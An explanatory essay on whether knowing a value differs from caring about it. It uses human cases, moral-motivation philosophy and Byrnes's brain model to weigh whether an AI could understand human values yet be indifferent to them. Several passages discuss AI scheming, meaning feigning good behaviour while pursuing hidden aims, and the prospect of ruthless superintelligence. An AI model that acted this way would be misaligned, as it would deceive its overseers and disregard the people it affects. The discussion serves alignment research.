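# Knowing and caring in the human brain, and what they show about AI systems

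## Why the human brain is used as a test case

People can know a value without caring about it. A nonreligious historian of medieval monasteries can state the rule that forbade healthy monks to eat the meat of four-footed animals. She can predict which monks in her documents would have objected to beef, and she can work out why they would have disagreed about turkey, a bird none of them had ever seen. Her expertise doesn't incline her to give up beef. Knowing a value here means being able to state it, predict how people who hold it will act, and apply it to new cases. Caring about a value means being moved by it for its own sake.

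McBride's *Detached Statements* (2017) discusses a similar example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. An Orthodox Jew who knows little of his own tradition asks a Catholic friend, an expert in Rabbinical law, what he should do. The Catholic tells him, and both understand that the answer states what Orthodox Judaism requires and that the Catholic does not himself think his friend ought to do it. The Catholic may still care about his friend and about getting the law right, just as the historian cares about getting the monks right. Such cases show that a person can understand a value thoroughly without being motivated by it, while other values motivate her.

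### The dispute about AI

This fact matters to a dispute about advanced AI. One side holds that an AI system could understand human values thoroughly and be indifferent to them. On this view, a system that plans around people has to predict them, which requires modelling what they value, but modelling those values doesn't make the system pursue them. *Resources for Chapter 5*, the online companion to a chapter of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that "AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount."

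Critics reply that this view treats goals as a separate component. Some AI designs do separate them. *Orthogonality is expensive* (Millidge, 2023) describes a planning system with three parts: a world model that predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function that ranks the predicted outcomes, and a planner that picks the best plan. An engineer could replace the reward function without changing the other two parts. The world model in such a system could represent a value as a fact about people while the reward function gave it no weight.

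Large neural networks do not start with these divisions, and the critics doubt that training creates them. AI Optimists' essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues against the prediction that AI systems will scheme, meaning that they will feign good behaviour while pursuing their own aims. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in a report that some analyses of scheming treat a model as if it had a "goal slot" cleanly separable from its "goal-achieving engine". The essay borrows these terms but rejects the picture, quoting Millidge's argument that an engine that could serve any goal would have to store information that is useless for the goal it actually has. Training should therefore favour a network that takes shortcuts suited to its task.

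The essay also proposes a different view of goals, goal reductionism, in which ascribing a goal to a system means sorting its behaviour into a pattern. On this view, the network has learned habits that particular contexts trigger, and there is no further fact about what it really wants. A goal reductionist can easily accept the case of the historian, because explaining a fast and keeping one are different patterns of behaviour. The human case therefore does not refute AI Optimists, but it is evidence against a stronger claim that is easy to draw from their picture, that learning a value and coming to act on it must be a single process in a system with no compartment for goals.

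Both sides of the debate over whether advanced AI will be ruthless use humans as evidence. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a dialogue by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, an imaginary optimist points out that almost none of the minds anyone has met, whether humans or language models, are ruthless. Byrnes answers that human kindness depends on evolved social instincts, and that language models are mild because they learned by imitating people. He expects a more powerful system that seeks outcomes by trial and planning to have neither source of restraint.

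### The argument from humans

The argument that this dispute calls for has five steps.

1. The human brain has no clean goal module, meaning no distinct part that holds a person's goals and that could change without a change in what the person knows. *The brain as a learning system guided by innate drives* and *Whether the brain has a goal module* test this premise.
2. People nonetheless know values that they do not care about. *What it means to know a value and to care about it* supplies the criteria; *Psychopathy: moral knowledge with weak moral concern* and *Loss of moral concern after brain damage and dementia* examine the clinical evidence; *Whether understanding other people's values leads to adopting them* asks whether the gap lasts in ordinary life.
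3. So knowing and caring can come apart in a system without a goal module. *Wanting, liking and expecting as separate processes* and *Drugs, brain stimulation and disease that change motivation* bear on this step, because they show how far motivation can shift while knowledge stays put, and what in the brain has to change for that to happen.
4. Networks trained end to end resemble brains in the respects that matter. *Lifelong reward in brains and fixed weights in trained networks* and *Whether humans are a good analogy for networks trained end to end* test this.
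5. So knowing and caring can come apart in trained networks too. *What the human case shows and what it leaves open* weighs this conclusion.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that a trained network could know human values and ignore them, not that this is likely. Similarly, the existence of the historian does not show that most people are unmoved by the moral rules they can recite. A single sound human example would refute the claim that caring must follow from knowing wherever there is no goal module, but estimating how often AI systems end up indifferent requires a different kind of evidence.

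Premise 1 is also open to question. Byrnes, who shares the fear of indifferent AI, argues in his *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that all human desires come directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on two small, old parts of the brain. He also argues that programmers who build a brain-like AI will find a "reward function slot" in their source code. If a reward function counts as a goal module, then people have one, and the historian is no longer an example of knowing without caring in a system that lacks a goal module. The argument would then fail at its first premise, although the fear of indifferent AI might still be justified for machines designed like the brain.

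### The parts of the brain involved

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain's two hemispheres. It carries out most of the processing for perception, language, planning and deliberate movement. The striatum, deep in each hemisphere, receives signals from nearly all of the cortex. It helps to select one action from several and to turn repeatedly successful actions into habits. The amygdala, an almond-shaped cluster of neurons in each temporal lobe (the part of the hemisphere behind the temple), learns which sights and sounds predict something good or bad. If a tone is followed by a shock a few times, a rat soon freezes at the tone alone, and damage to the amygdala largely eliminates that learning.

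Two other structures regulate the body's basic needs. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, weighs about four grams in an adult. It regulates temperature and hormones, and drives hunger and thirst. It also affects social behaviour. Byrnes notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heartbeat and wakefulness. According to Byrnes, these two structures contain largely innate circuits that steer the cortex, which is mostly untrained at birth.

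The upper brainstem also contains most of the brain's dopamine cells, which send this chemical messenger along fibres to the striatum, the amygdala and the cortex. Many of them fire in a burst when an outcome is better than the animal expected and pause when it is worse. Researchers commonly interpret these bursts and pauses as a teaching signal that strengthens or weakens the connections that led to the outcome. Dopamine also affects how strongly a reward attracts an animal at the moment of choice, and this separate role is important for the human evidence.

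### Reward, value and training

A reward is an event that makes a learner more likely to repeat what led to it. A reward function is the rule that determines which events count as rewarding and by how much. A programmer might give a chess program one point for a win and nothing for anything else. For animals, evolution has supplied the rule, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. A system that learns only from reward makes no progress without such a rule. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games, which would keep making random moves forever if its reward were always zero.

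A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will bring. "Value" has no moral sense here. Suppose a rat finds food at the end of a corridor every morning. On the first day, only the eating is rewarding. After a week, the entrance to the corridor has a high value for the rat, although the rat has never been fed there. That estimate combines a fact about the world (the corridor leads to food) with a rule about what is good (food is). If the experimenter replaces the food with something the rat dislikes, a learner that relies only on stored estimates has to relearn them from new experience. Millidge makes the same point about AI, that behaviour learned under one reward function may be very bad under another.

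This complicates the search for a goal module. A brain or a machine could have a separate reward function and still have its learned values mixed in with its knowledge. Millidge concludes that separation is a matter of degree, and that neither humans nor powerful deep learning systems fully separate their goals from everything else.

An artificial neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects later units. A large language model has billions of them. In end-to-end training, developers adjust all the weights together from one training signal. They give the network an example, compute a single number for how far its output fell short, and calculate which way to change each weight to reduce that number. They then shift all the weights slightly in those directions and repeat the process with many more examples. They do not reserve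 any of the weights for goals.

Training of this kind can leave out the knowledge that the argument from humans requires. Millidge observes that a network trained end to end on reward alone learns only information that bears on that reward. A network trained only to win at Go would know nothing about fasting or fairness, so the question of whether it cared about them would not arise. Language models differ because developers first train them to predict human writing, which requires some understanding of what monks, atheists and swindlers each value, regardless of how the model itself later behaves.

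### What a dissociation can show

Much of the human evidence consists of dissociations. A dissociation is single when damage or disease impairs one ability and spares another, and double when each ability can fail without the other. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, says that the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea of double dissociation in 1955, and illustrates it with two patients. After surgeons removed parts of both of HM's temporal lobes, he could still repeat a string of six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF showed the reverse after a severe head injury. He could recall only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally.

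HM's case alone did not contradict the accepted theory of memory. According to that theory, information enters long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and something more. HM might have lost only the additional part. KF's pattern should not have existed under this theory, and the psychologist Tim Shallice called it theoretically impossible when he first heard of the case. A single dissociation may also occur simply because one task is harder than the other. Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but fails at rare ones, which nobody would take as evidence of two reading systems.

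A double dissociation can mislead in the same way unless researchers compare the patients with each other as well as comparing each patient's own scores. For example, one brain system might perform two tasks, with scores on the first holding up under mild damage and then collapsing, while scores on the second fall steadily. A patient with mild damage might score 95 on the first task and 70 on the second, and a patient with severe damage 10 and 30. Each patient does better on a different task, which looks like a double dissociation, but the first patient scores higher than the second on both, and different amounts of damage to the one system explain all four scores. To rule this out, the first patient must do better than the second on one task and worse on the other.

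Even a double dissociation does not prove that two separate modules exist. Davies argues that the step from double dissociation to modules is an inference to the best explanation, and other explanations are sometimes better. For example, two people may be blind in different parts of the visual field, each seeing where the other cannot, even though the cells serving both parts belong to one continuous map. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, studied a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings and had no separable components. Damaging some of its connections impaired its reading of abstract words more, while damaging others impaired its reading of concrete words more. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism. They attributed these to chance, since a few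 of many damaged copies will fall in the tails of a bell curve and look selectively impaired. The psychologist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably reveal the structure of the mind. Other modellers maintain that a network in which every unit serves every task produces no genuine double dissociation.

These limits help the argument from humans, which needs knowing and caring to dissociate without a goal module, whereas neuropsychologists usually want to infer separate modules from a dissociation. Plaut's network shows that selective failure can occur in a trained system with no separable components, though that failure concerned kinds of words and followed deliberate damage. For someone who still accepts the older inference, the more cleanly a brain injury removes a person's concern for others and leaves the knowledge of right and wrong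 intact, the more it suggests that the brain keeps the two in different places, and the weaker premise 1 becomes.

The worry about AI requires only that a system could know about a value without caring about it. Caring without knowing may not be fully possible, since a person who is moved by a value for its own sake presumably has some grasp of it. Without clear cases of caring without knowing, unequal test difficulty could explain the human evidence. A patient may pass a questionnaire about right and wrong because it is easy, yet be indifferent because of a subtler loss of understanding that the questionnaire cannot detect.

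Researchers who draw conclusions from patients usually assume that an injury removes a component from a normal mind and adds nothing new, which Davies lists among the field's working assumptions. That is a reasonable guess about an adult who has had a stroke, but it is much less safe for a lifelong condition such as psychopathy, in which the unusual pattern is present from early in life and the brain has developed around it.

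## What it means to know a value and to care about it

Two people can give the same answers to a questionnaire about right and wrong, one because she lives by the rules and the other because she has only memorised them. So when a clinician says that a patient "knows right from wrong", we learn little about how well the patient knows this or whether they care. People can know a value to different degrees, and some who seem indifferent to a value still care about it.

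### Four grades of knowing

A schoolgirl who isn't Muslim may be able to recite the rule that Muslims eat and drink nothing between dawn and sunset during Ramadan, and know nothing more about the fast. If she can also predict that a classmate's diabetic grandfather will probably not fast, and that his family won't think less of him, she knows something about how people live with the rule. She extends the value when she works out how it applies in a case the rule doesn't cover, such as that of an astronaut who sees a sunrise every ninety minutes. She can do this well without settling the question, as long as she finds the answers that thoughtful Muslims would argue over. She understands why the fast matters to them if she can explain what a Muslim believes he is doing when he goes hungry, and why he would feel he had lost something by eating in secret.

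People usually learn to recite, predict, extend and grasp in that order, but not always. A child in a strict household may predict what will anger his father long before he can state the rule.

Extending and grasping are the hardest to tell apart from outside. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, considers people who sort actions correctly into kinds of wrong because they have picked up the pattern in other people's verdicts, without understanding the reasons behind it. His boxing example suggests a test. Punching people is generally wrong, but boxers waive their right not to be punched. Someone who has noticed only that people condemn punches will misjudge a boxing match, while someone who understands why they condemn them will see that consent matters. A bright person can also learn the exception for boxing without understanding it, so the test works only with cases she hasn't met before.

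Levy also doubts that such people have moral knowledge. To know that cruelty is wrong, a person has to believe that it is, and tracking how others use the word "wrong" falls well short of belief. He contrasts an anthropologist's own moral beliefs with her beliefs about how a particular culture uses moral language. All four grades are knowledge about a value, so someone could have all of them and still think the value mistaken.

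### Three marks of caring

A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheats lose customers isn't moved by honesty for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a stricter requirement from the philosopher Michael Smith, who argues that a good person cares directly about justice, equality and the welfare of those she loves. If her only direct concern were to do what is right, and she helped a friend only because it was right, she would have what Smith calls "a fetish or moral vice". Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that a wish to help may begin as a product of the desire to be moral and later operate without it. If she is right, a person's motive can change while her conduct stays the same, and we can't tell from a single good deed which motive produced it.

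A sacrifice that nobody sees is better evidence that someone cares about a value. A shopkeeper who runs after a tourist to return a forgotten banknote, on the tourist's last day in town, has no repeat business to protect. He could still be protecting his good opinion of himself, or he may believe that God is watching, so an unobserved sacrifice rules out the most common ulterior motives but not all of them.

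The remaining mark is how a person reacts when something thwarts the value. *Ethical Judgment and Motivation* (Faraci and McPherson, 2016) retells a story by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe about a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match item for item. But if both include butter and the cart has none, the shopper goes back for the butter, whereas the detective corrects her list. Philosophers use the story to explain that a desire prompts a person to change the world to fit it, while a belief is something a person should change to fit the world. The historian of monasteries is in the detective's position. When she finds that an abbot ate beef, she amends her notes, while a devout monk who found out might have been ashamed of his abbot.

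No single mark is enough to show that someone cares about something, partly because the word "desire" covers several things. The 2007 blog post *affect drive and evaluation*, from Philosophy, et cetera, separates pleasant feeling, sheer behavioural force and reflective endorsement, and points out that someone might act compulsively, feel nothing about it and judge the act to be bad. A man who checks the stove eleven times a night goes to real trouble with nobody watching, but he doesn't care about stove-checking for its own sake and would be glad to lose the urge.

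### Weakness of will and depression

A person who fails to act on a value may still care about it. *Weakness of the will and the appearance of the good* (2008), a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes, defines weakness of will as doing something intentionally while judging that it is not the best thing to do, all things considered. A father who has promised to stop drinking and pours himself a whisky still wants to keep his promise, but his desire for the drink is stronger. He may hide the bottle from himself or regret the drink the next morning, which he would have no reason to do if he didn't care about the promise.

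Weakness of will is harder to distinguish from compulsion. Tenenbaum (1999) notes in *The Judgment of a Weak Will* that if weakness of will is simply motivation that departs from judgement, it is hard to explain why weak-willed people seem to act freely and compulsive people do not. This problem matters for blame, but it matters less for distinguishing either group from people who are indifferent, since the weak-willed and the compulsive would both rather have acted otherwise.

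Depression is a harder case because the motivation itself may disappear. In "Desiring the Bad" (1979), Michael Stocker argues against the old idea that people must be attracted to whatever they believe is good. He observes that tiredness, apathy or despair can weaken a person's desire for the good without changing his belief that there is good to be done. Such a person, he writes, "sees all the good to be won or saved" but lacks the will or strength to seek it (quoted in Swartzer 2015, *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*). In Alfred Mele's fuller example, Eve unexpectedly loses her husband and children, and in the depression that follows she has no motivation to care for her sick uncle, although she still recognises that she has a duty to him.

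Stocker also describes a politician who isn't ill. He believes it would be good to help certain people, but he is bitter about how he was treated and has stopped caring about them. A defender of the old idea could say that he is choosing a rival good, his own peace of mind. Stocker answers that the politician may simply want those people to go without his help, and that dislike explains this well enough without a selfish motive.

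Eve and the politician both endorse something that no longer moves them, so we can't tell depression from indifference by endorsement alone. The extent of the loss is more informative. Eve has stopped caring about everything that used to matter to her, while the politician has stopped caring about only one group of people. If someone could restore their old concern, Eve would presumably want it back, but the politician might well refuse.

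Real depression may differ from the philosophers' picture of it. Cholbi (2011), in *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation*, argues from empirical evidence that depressed people lack normal motivation only when judging their own happiness and well-being, and that their moral judgements motivate them as usual. *Depression and the Good* (Blog of the APA, 2023), by a writer who has been severely depressed, rejects the premise that such people want nothing, but agrees that depression can leave a person with no motivation to get out of bed. If either is right, a patient like Eve is rarer than the philosophical literature suggests, and a flat manner in a clinic is weak evidence that someone has stopped caring about other people.

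### The dispute over whether moral judgement must motivate

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely judge that she ought to do something and have no motivation to do it. On the simplest version of internalism, anyone who makes such a judgment is necessarily motivated to act on it, at least a little. Externalists say that judgment and motivation usually go together but don't have to.

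To support internalism, Smith imagines wondering whether to give to a famine appeal until a friend convinces him that he should. When the collector knocks, everyone expects him to give, and if he doesn't, they look for a special explanation, such as a further change of mind or weakness of will. Nobody would be puzzled if he had merely learned that giving was good etiquette and then kept his money. Since depression looks like one of the special explanations, Smith claims only that moral judgement motivates people who are practically rational. Adina Roskies objects that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, the claim is true by definition and uninformative. She also thinks that some patients with brain damage are counterexamples to stronger versions, an argument that *Loss of moral concern after brain damage and dementia* examines.

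David Brink defends externalism. In his example, a man believes that fairness requires him to keep a burdensome promise, he wants to be fair, and so he keeps it. Without the desire, Brink says, the belief "would lead nowhere (or elsewhere)". Almost everyone may have this desire, because something like sympathy may run deep in human nature, but on this view it is separate from the belief, and a person could lack it. An amoralist is someone who lacks it, and who makes moral judgements but is wholly indifferent to them.

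Imagine an amoralist called Vera, who teaches a course on promises. She can state the rules, predict who will be offended when a promise is broken, judge unfamiliar cases and explain movingly why people need to rely on one another. But she breaks her own promises whenever it suits her. She isn't depressed or fighting temptation, and when a colleague protests, she readily agrees that what she did was wrong.

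Brink would accept her claim that she believes it was wrong and has no desire to be fair. R. M. Hare would say that she is using "wrong" in inverted commas, to report what other people call wrong without holding that opinion herself, as a traveller might write that in a certain town "justice" involves a lot of public beatings. Smith would say that either she doesn't really judge the act wrong or she is practically irrational.

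John McDowell would say the fault is in Vera's understanding. On his view, a virtuous person not only holds moral beliefs but sees each situation in light of a wider conception of how to live, and seeing it that way is enough to motivate her. Vera can describe the colleague she let down in as much detail as anyone, but she doesn't see his disappointment as a virtuous person would. If McDowell is right, nobody has the highest grade of knowing a value without caring about it, because fully understanding why a value matters includes being moved by it.

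These philosophers could agree about everything Vera has said and done so far, but their dispute looks less verbal if their readings lead to different expectations about what else she will do. If Hare is right, she should admit, when she has nothing to gain by pretending, that she doesn't regard promises as binding on her. Levy makes the same prediction about psychopaths, whom some philosophers treat as real amoralists. If Smith is right that she is irrational in more than name, she should be irrational in other ways too, perhaps by failing to act on her own plans. McDowell's reading would be most convincing if Vera overlooked things that caring people notice, such as a friend's unspoken hurt. If she passed every such test, it would be hard to say what her understanding lacked apart from caring.

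Depression doesn't prove externalism, even if cases like Eve's are real. Internalists can answer that depressed people still have some motivation, too weak for them to notice. Swartzer adds that a case of someone judging without being moved shows, at most, that judgement sometimes fails to motivate. To conclude that judgement is never the source of motivation, an externalist must also assume that no state can be the source if it can exist without motivating. That assumption would probably rule out desires too, and most externalists believe that desires move people.

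Both camps also appeal to what ordinary speakers would say. In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund asked 176 people, almost all of them students, about Anna, who watches a programme on a famine and has no motivation at all to give money. Participants said whether she could still think that she was morally required to give. With no further details, 76 percent said yes. The figure was 79 percent when the story added that Anna was mentally healthy, and also when it said she was deeply depressed, but it fell to 42 percent when she was a psychopath. These answers count against internalists who think that their view follows from the meaning of moral words, but they only show how people talk about Anna, so they don't settle whether anyone like her exists.

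The argument from humans can hold however this debate is settled, because it does not depend on amoralists being possible. Internalists make a claim about a person's own judgement that she ought to do something, and the historian of monasteries makes no such judgement about beef. Even if McDowell is right that an indifferent person cannot grasp a value, she can still recite, predict and extend it.

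### Four test cases

An anthropologist who has spent twenty years with a community may know its taboos thoroughly. She may also seem to care about them, keeping them when she is alone in the forest and getting upset when a visitor breaks one. Her reaction if the community abandoned a taboo would show what she cares about. An elder who holds the value would mourn it, while she might feel sorry for the elder and otherwise see the change only as something to write about. In that case, she cares about the people, and perhaps about behaving well as a guest, but not about the taboo itself.

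A former believer can remember from the inside why a value mattered to him. A lapsed Catholic can recall the relief of confession and explain it to others, yet he no longer goes. McDowell could reply that he remembers understanding something he no longer understands, but his conversation need not reveal this. He may also still flinch at blasphemy decades later, so a reaction can outlast the caring that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different case, in which an aid worker decides after twenty years of helping the sick and poor that she has done enough. She loses all motivation, although she still thinks she ought to go on. Some internalists accommodate her by requiring only that related judgements, such as her own earlier ones, came with motivation. They don't need this change to accommodate the former believer, because he has given up the judgement along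 with the motivation.

A confidence trickster's knowledge is practical and may be uneven. He can predict whom a widow will trust, invent a new story for each victim, and expect that shame will keep her from going to the police. But he may not be able to say what fairness requires between two strangers with nothing worth stealing, since he never needs to know that for his work. He may keep small promises for months, at some expense, while he waits for the large sum. So he can pass for honest until he is sure that nobody will catch him, and if the plan fails, he is angry about the lost money. In court he may feign remorse and say he knows it was "wrong", hoping for a shorter sentence. He would then be using the word in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to mean what other people call wrong. A trickster who privately agreed that it was wrong and didn't mind would be Brink's amoralist, and the judge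 might not be able to tell the two apart.

A tone-deaf music scholar is the best model for McDowell's reading. She can use scores and criticism to state the rules of harmony, predict which performances audiences will praise and identify where an unfamiliar piece breaks convention. Concerts don't move her because she can't hear what moves other listeners. Despite this gap in perception, she may care enough about music to give up her savings to keep the orchestra going. But anyone can detect her tone-deafness by playing two melodies and asking whether they are the same. If people who are indifferent to morality resemble her, they should fail some comparable test, even when they do well on verbal questions.

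Each case in the following sections therefore raises two questions. The first is which grade of knowing is intact. The person may only be able to recite the value, or may also be able to predict what people who hold it will do, extend it to new cases and explain why it matters to those people. The second is which mark of caring is missing. The person may not be moved by the value for its own sake, may not give something up for it when nobody is watching, or may not mind when something thwarts it.

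## The brain as a learning system guided by innate drives

A newborn baby breathes, sucks and cries when she is hungry, but she knows nothing about money, cake or fairness. Steven Byrnes bases his account of human motivation on this contrast in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series of posts he revised in January 2026. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out untrained, and a steering subsystem, which works from birth and supplies the drives. If he is right, people know about values through the learning subsystem but can care about them only with help from the steering subsystem, which would explain how someone can know about a value without caring about it.

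### Learning from scratch

Byrnes defines his central term in the second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026). A part of the brain learns from scratch if its signals at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only as it learns during the animal's life. He compares such a part to a blank flash drive, which is useless until someone stores something on it, and to an artificial neural network whose weights start as random numbers.

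Genes can still determine much about such a region, including the rules by which its connections strengthen and weaken, the broad wiring between areas, how fast each area learns, and the age at which it learns best. They don't supply the content it learns. On this view, a newborn's cortex is ready to find patterns in what she sees but has found hardly any yet.

Learning from scratch can also produce behaviour that most people would call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but doesn't specify how to sing one. The bird tries out sounds, keeps the ones its brainstem rates highly, and learns to sing a good song. A circuit can change with experience without learning from scratch. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won. Byrnes regards this as little more than a tally, whereas a learning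 algorithm may adjust millions of numbers.

Byrnes assigns the whole cortex to the learning subsystem, including the hippocampus, which stores memories of events. He also includes the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum (the tightly folded structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement). The cortex and striatum make up about 80 percent of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about 10 percent. He estimates that over 90 percent of the brain learns from scratch. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, with a few smaller structures such as parts of the pallidum, which lies beside the striatum.

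If Byrnes is right, the hypothalamus and brainstem must produce nearly everything useful that a newborn does. He cites the developmental researchers Blumberg and Adolph, who claimed in 2023 that the cortex does not control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gradually gains control over the first year and beyond. But infant studies are hard to interpret. Two respected books report that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may not be imitating. By three months, a baby has been awake for about four million seconds, so a skill that appears at that age may be learned rather than innate.

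Byrnes also draws evidence from anatomy. The cortex has a broadly similar structure throughout, although different areas handle sight, speech and planning. A single learning method could produce all these abilities from different inputs, and Byrnes can't see how else such similar areas could do such different jobs. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells. He thinks each one connects to nearby inputs at random, because the genome is too small to specify so many connections. The cells that receive signals from the granule cells would then have to learn what those signals mean.

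He says he is confident mostly because he has assumed learning from scratch for years and kept finding satisfying explanations of facts about the brain. This support would be stronger if other researchers had tested those explanations. He reports that most neuroscientists have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch, and that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably reject his answer. *Whether the brain has a goal module* covers that dispute.

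### Innate circuits and their own senses

In the third post, *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to what programmers call business logic, such as the lines in a tax program that attach a particular form if the customer lives in Texas. No general principle generates these rules, so a programmer has to write each one separately. Evolution has accumulated similar rules in the hypothalamus and brainstem. For example, a cold animal gets goosebumps. An underfed animal feels hungry and becomes less fertile and less sensitive to pain, and its cortex starts to receive a reward signal when it gets food.

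Some of these rules work without the learning subsystem. A mouse has a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey, and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run away. A mouse that had to learn this response by trial and error might be killed before it learned.

Other rules train the learning subsystem. Byrnes suggests, as a simplified example, that the human brainstem sends a reward signal for gaining social status and the squirrel brainstem sends one for burying nuts in autumn. Similar learning systems in the two species would then learn very different things.

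The mouse's escape circuit needs some way to detect the dark shape. Byrnes argues that it can't rely on the visual cortex. The cortex learns which patterns to detect, so the neurons that come to respond to expanding dark shapes, if any do, will differ from one mouse to another. Genes therefore can't specify in advance which cortical neurons to connect to the escape circuit.

The steering subsystem needs its own visual system, which Byrnes identifies as the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that processes input from the eyes. Taste signals also go to two places, an area of the cortex and a cluster of cells in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. The neuroscientist David Linden considers this kind of duplication clumsy design. Byrnes thinks a good engineer would duplicate these systems on purpose, because an innate detector suits dangers that every member of the species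 faces, while a learned one can pick out something as specific as the smell of a particular tree.

The problem is worse for abstract ideas. A debt has no characteristic look, sound or smell that an innate circuit could detect. Byrnes also mentions grades, popularity and soy sauce, and justice is similar. Some pattern of activity in an adult's cortex represents justice, but genes can't specify in advance which neurons will take part, so they can't wire a reward signal directly to those neurons. Yet people will give up money, and sometimes food, for the sake of justice. Byrnes therefore has to explain how innate circuits can influence people's feelings about ideas that those circuits can't represent.

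### How a drive attaches to a concept

Byrnes's solution is a set of predictors that he calls thought assessors, which he places mainly in the striatum and amygdala. Each one learns to predict a particular response of the steering subsystem, such as salivation, goosebumps, crying or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. There may be hundreds or thousands of them. One predicts valence, the brain's overall evaluation of the current thought or plan as good or bad. The predictors receive signals from the cortex, so they can base their predictions on anything the person is thinking about.

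He illustrates this with his own wish to eat prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. As he lifted his first forkful, he already had a concept of the cake and, if asked, would have said sincerely that it was going to be very good. But he didn't expect this "viscerally", meaning that his thought assessors predicted only mild pleasure.

When he took the bite, taste signals went both to his cortex, which updated what he knew about the cake, and to his medulla, where innate circuits treated the taste as very good. He salivated, his heart rate changed and his brain registered strong positive valence. His thought assessors had predicted a weaker response, so the steering subsystem's signals corrected them. The correction strengthened their response to whatever had been active in his cortex just before, including the idea of himself eating prinsesstårta, so they now predict something good when he has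 that idea.

Two years later, an idle thought about the cake has slightly positive valence. A thought about how he might get some has higher valence, and a firm decision to order it has higher valence still, because he learned early in life that plans lead to real rewards more often than daydreams do. The brain tends to keep a thought with positive valence, and to discard one with negative valence and try another. So his thoughts progress from daydreaming to planning, and he rings the bakery or drops hints to his family before his birthday, even though no innate circuit treats ringing a bakery as good.

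Knowing and wanting can also diverge partway through the plan. Suppose he feels sick when he picks up the phone. A thought assessor predicts that the call will lead to eating, and the innate circuits that register nausea lower the call's valence. He knows that he will have recovered by next week and will enjoy the cake, but ordering it still feels unpleasant. He may order it anyway, perhaps because he likes to think of himself as a sensible planner.

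*social agency*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses doubt that Byrnes would be planning with a learned model of the world at all. It argues that he has picked up from other people an association between thinking about food and ordering it. That may better explain how he arrives at the phone call, but it doesn't explain why the cake appeals to him, which is the part of the example that bears on caring.

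Thought assessors could also connect innate reactions to things a person has never experienced directly. Adam Marblestone, who heads the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, gives an example in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. An innate circuit makes people flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them. A predictor in the amygdala learns which thoughts tend to come just before a flinch, including the idea of a spider. After that, a person may become frightened just from hearing that there is a spider on her back. The innate circuit responds only to crude sensory signals, but the predictor can use everything she has learned about spiders.

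### The reward prediction error

Reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from reward, has a standard formula for this kind of correction:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the learner's situation at one moment, s′ is its situation at the next, and r is the reward that arrives in between. V is the value function, so V(s) and V(s′) are the learner's estimates of how valuable the two situations are. γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. δ (delta) is the reward prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than the estimate V(s) and negative when they turn out worse. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(s), and that fraction is the learning rate, α (alpha).

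Suppose that lifting the first forkful has an estimated value of 2, the bite brings a reward of 10, and the rest of the slice has an estimated value of 5. If γ is 0.8 and α is 0.5, then δ = 10 + (0.8 × 5) − 2 = 12, and the estimated value of lifting the fork rises from 2 to 2 + (0.5 × 12) = 8.

Next time, the eater opens the cake box, an action with an estimated value of 0.4. Opening it brings no reward, but it leads to lifting the fork, which now has a value of 8. So δ = 0 + (0.8 × 8) − 0.4 = 6, and the value of opening the box rises to 3.4. With further repetition, earlier steps can become attractive too.

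If the reward and the other numbers stay the same, the value of lifting the fork levels off at 14, where the error is 10 + (0.8 × 5) − 14 = 0. The cake is as rewarding as before, but the eater no longer learns anything from it. In an essay in Asterisk, Marblestone notes that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel this error, which is the main reason neuroscientists adopted the formula.

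Byrnes accepts the general approach, called temporal-difference learning, but changes what V estimates. In the standard version, V estimates the sum of all future rewards. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (2024), he argues that the brain's estimate is closer to the next reward alone, whenever it comes. When innate circuits have direct evidence, such as a taste, their signal replaces the prediction. Otherwise, each prediction is the target for the one before it.

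In his version, the first bite would produce an error of 10 − 2 = 8, with no separate term for the rest of the slice. He says that when he stubs his toe, forty seconds of pain does not seem twice as bad as twenty, although a simple sum would make it twice as bad. He thinks the difference matters little for his overall account.

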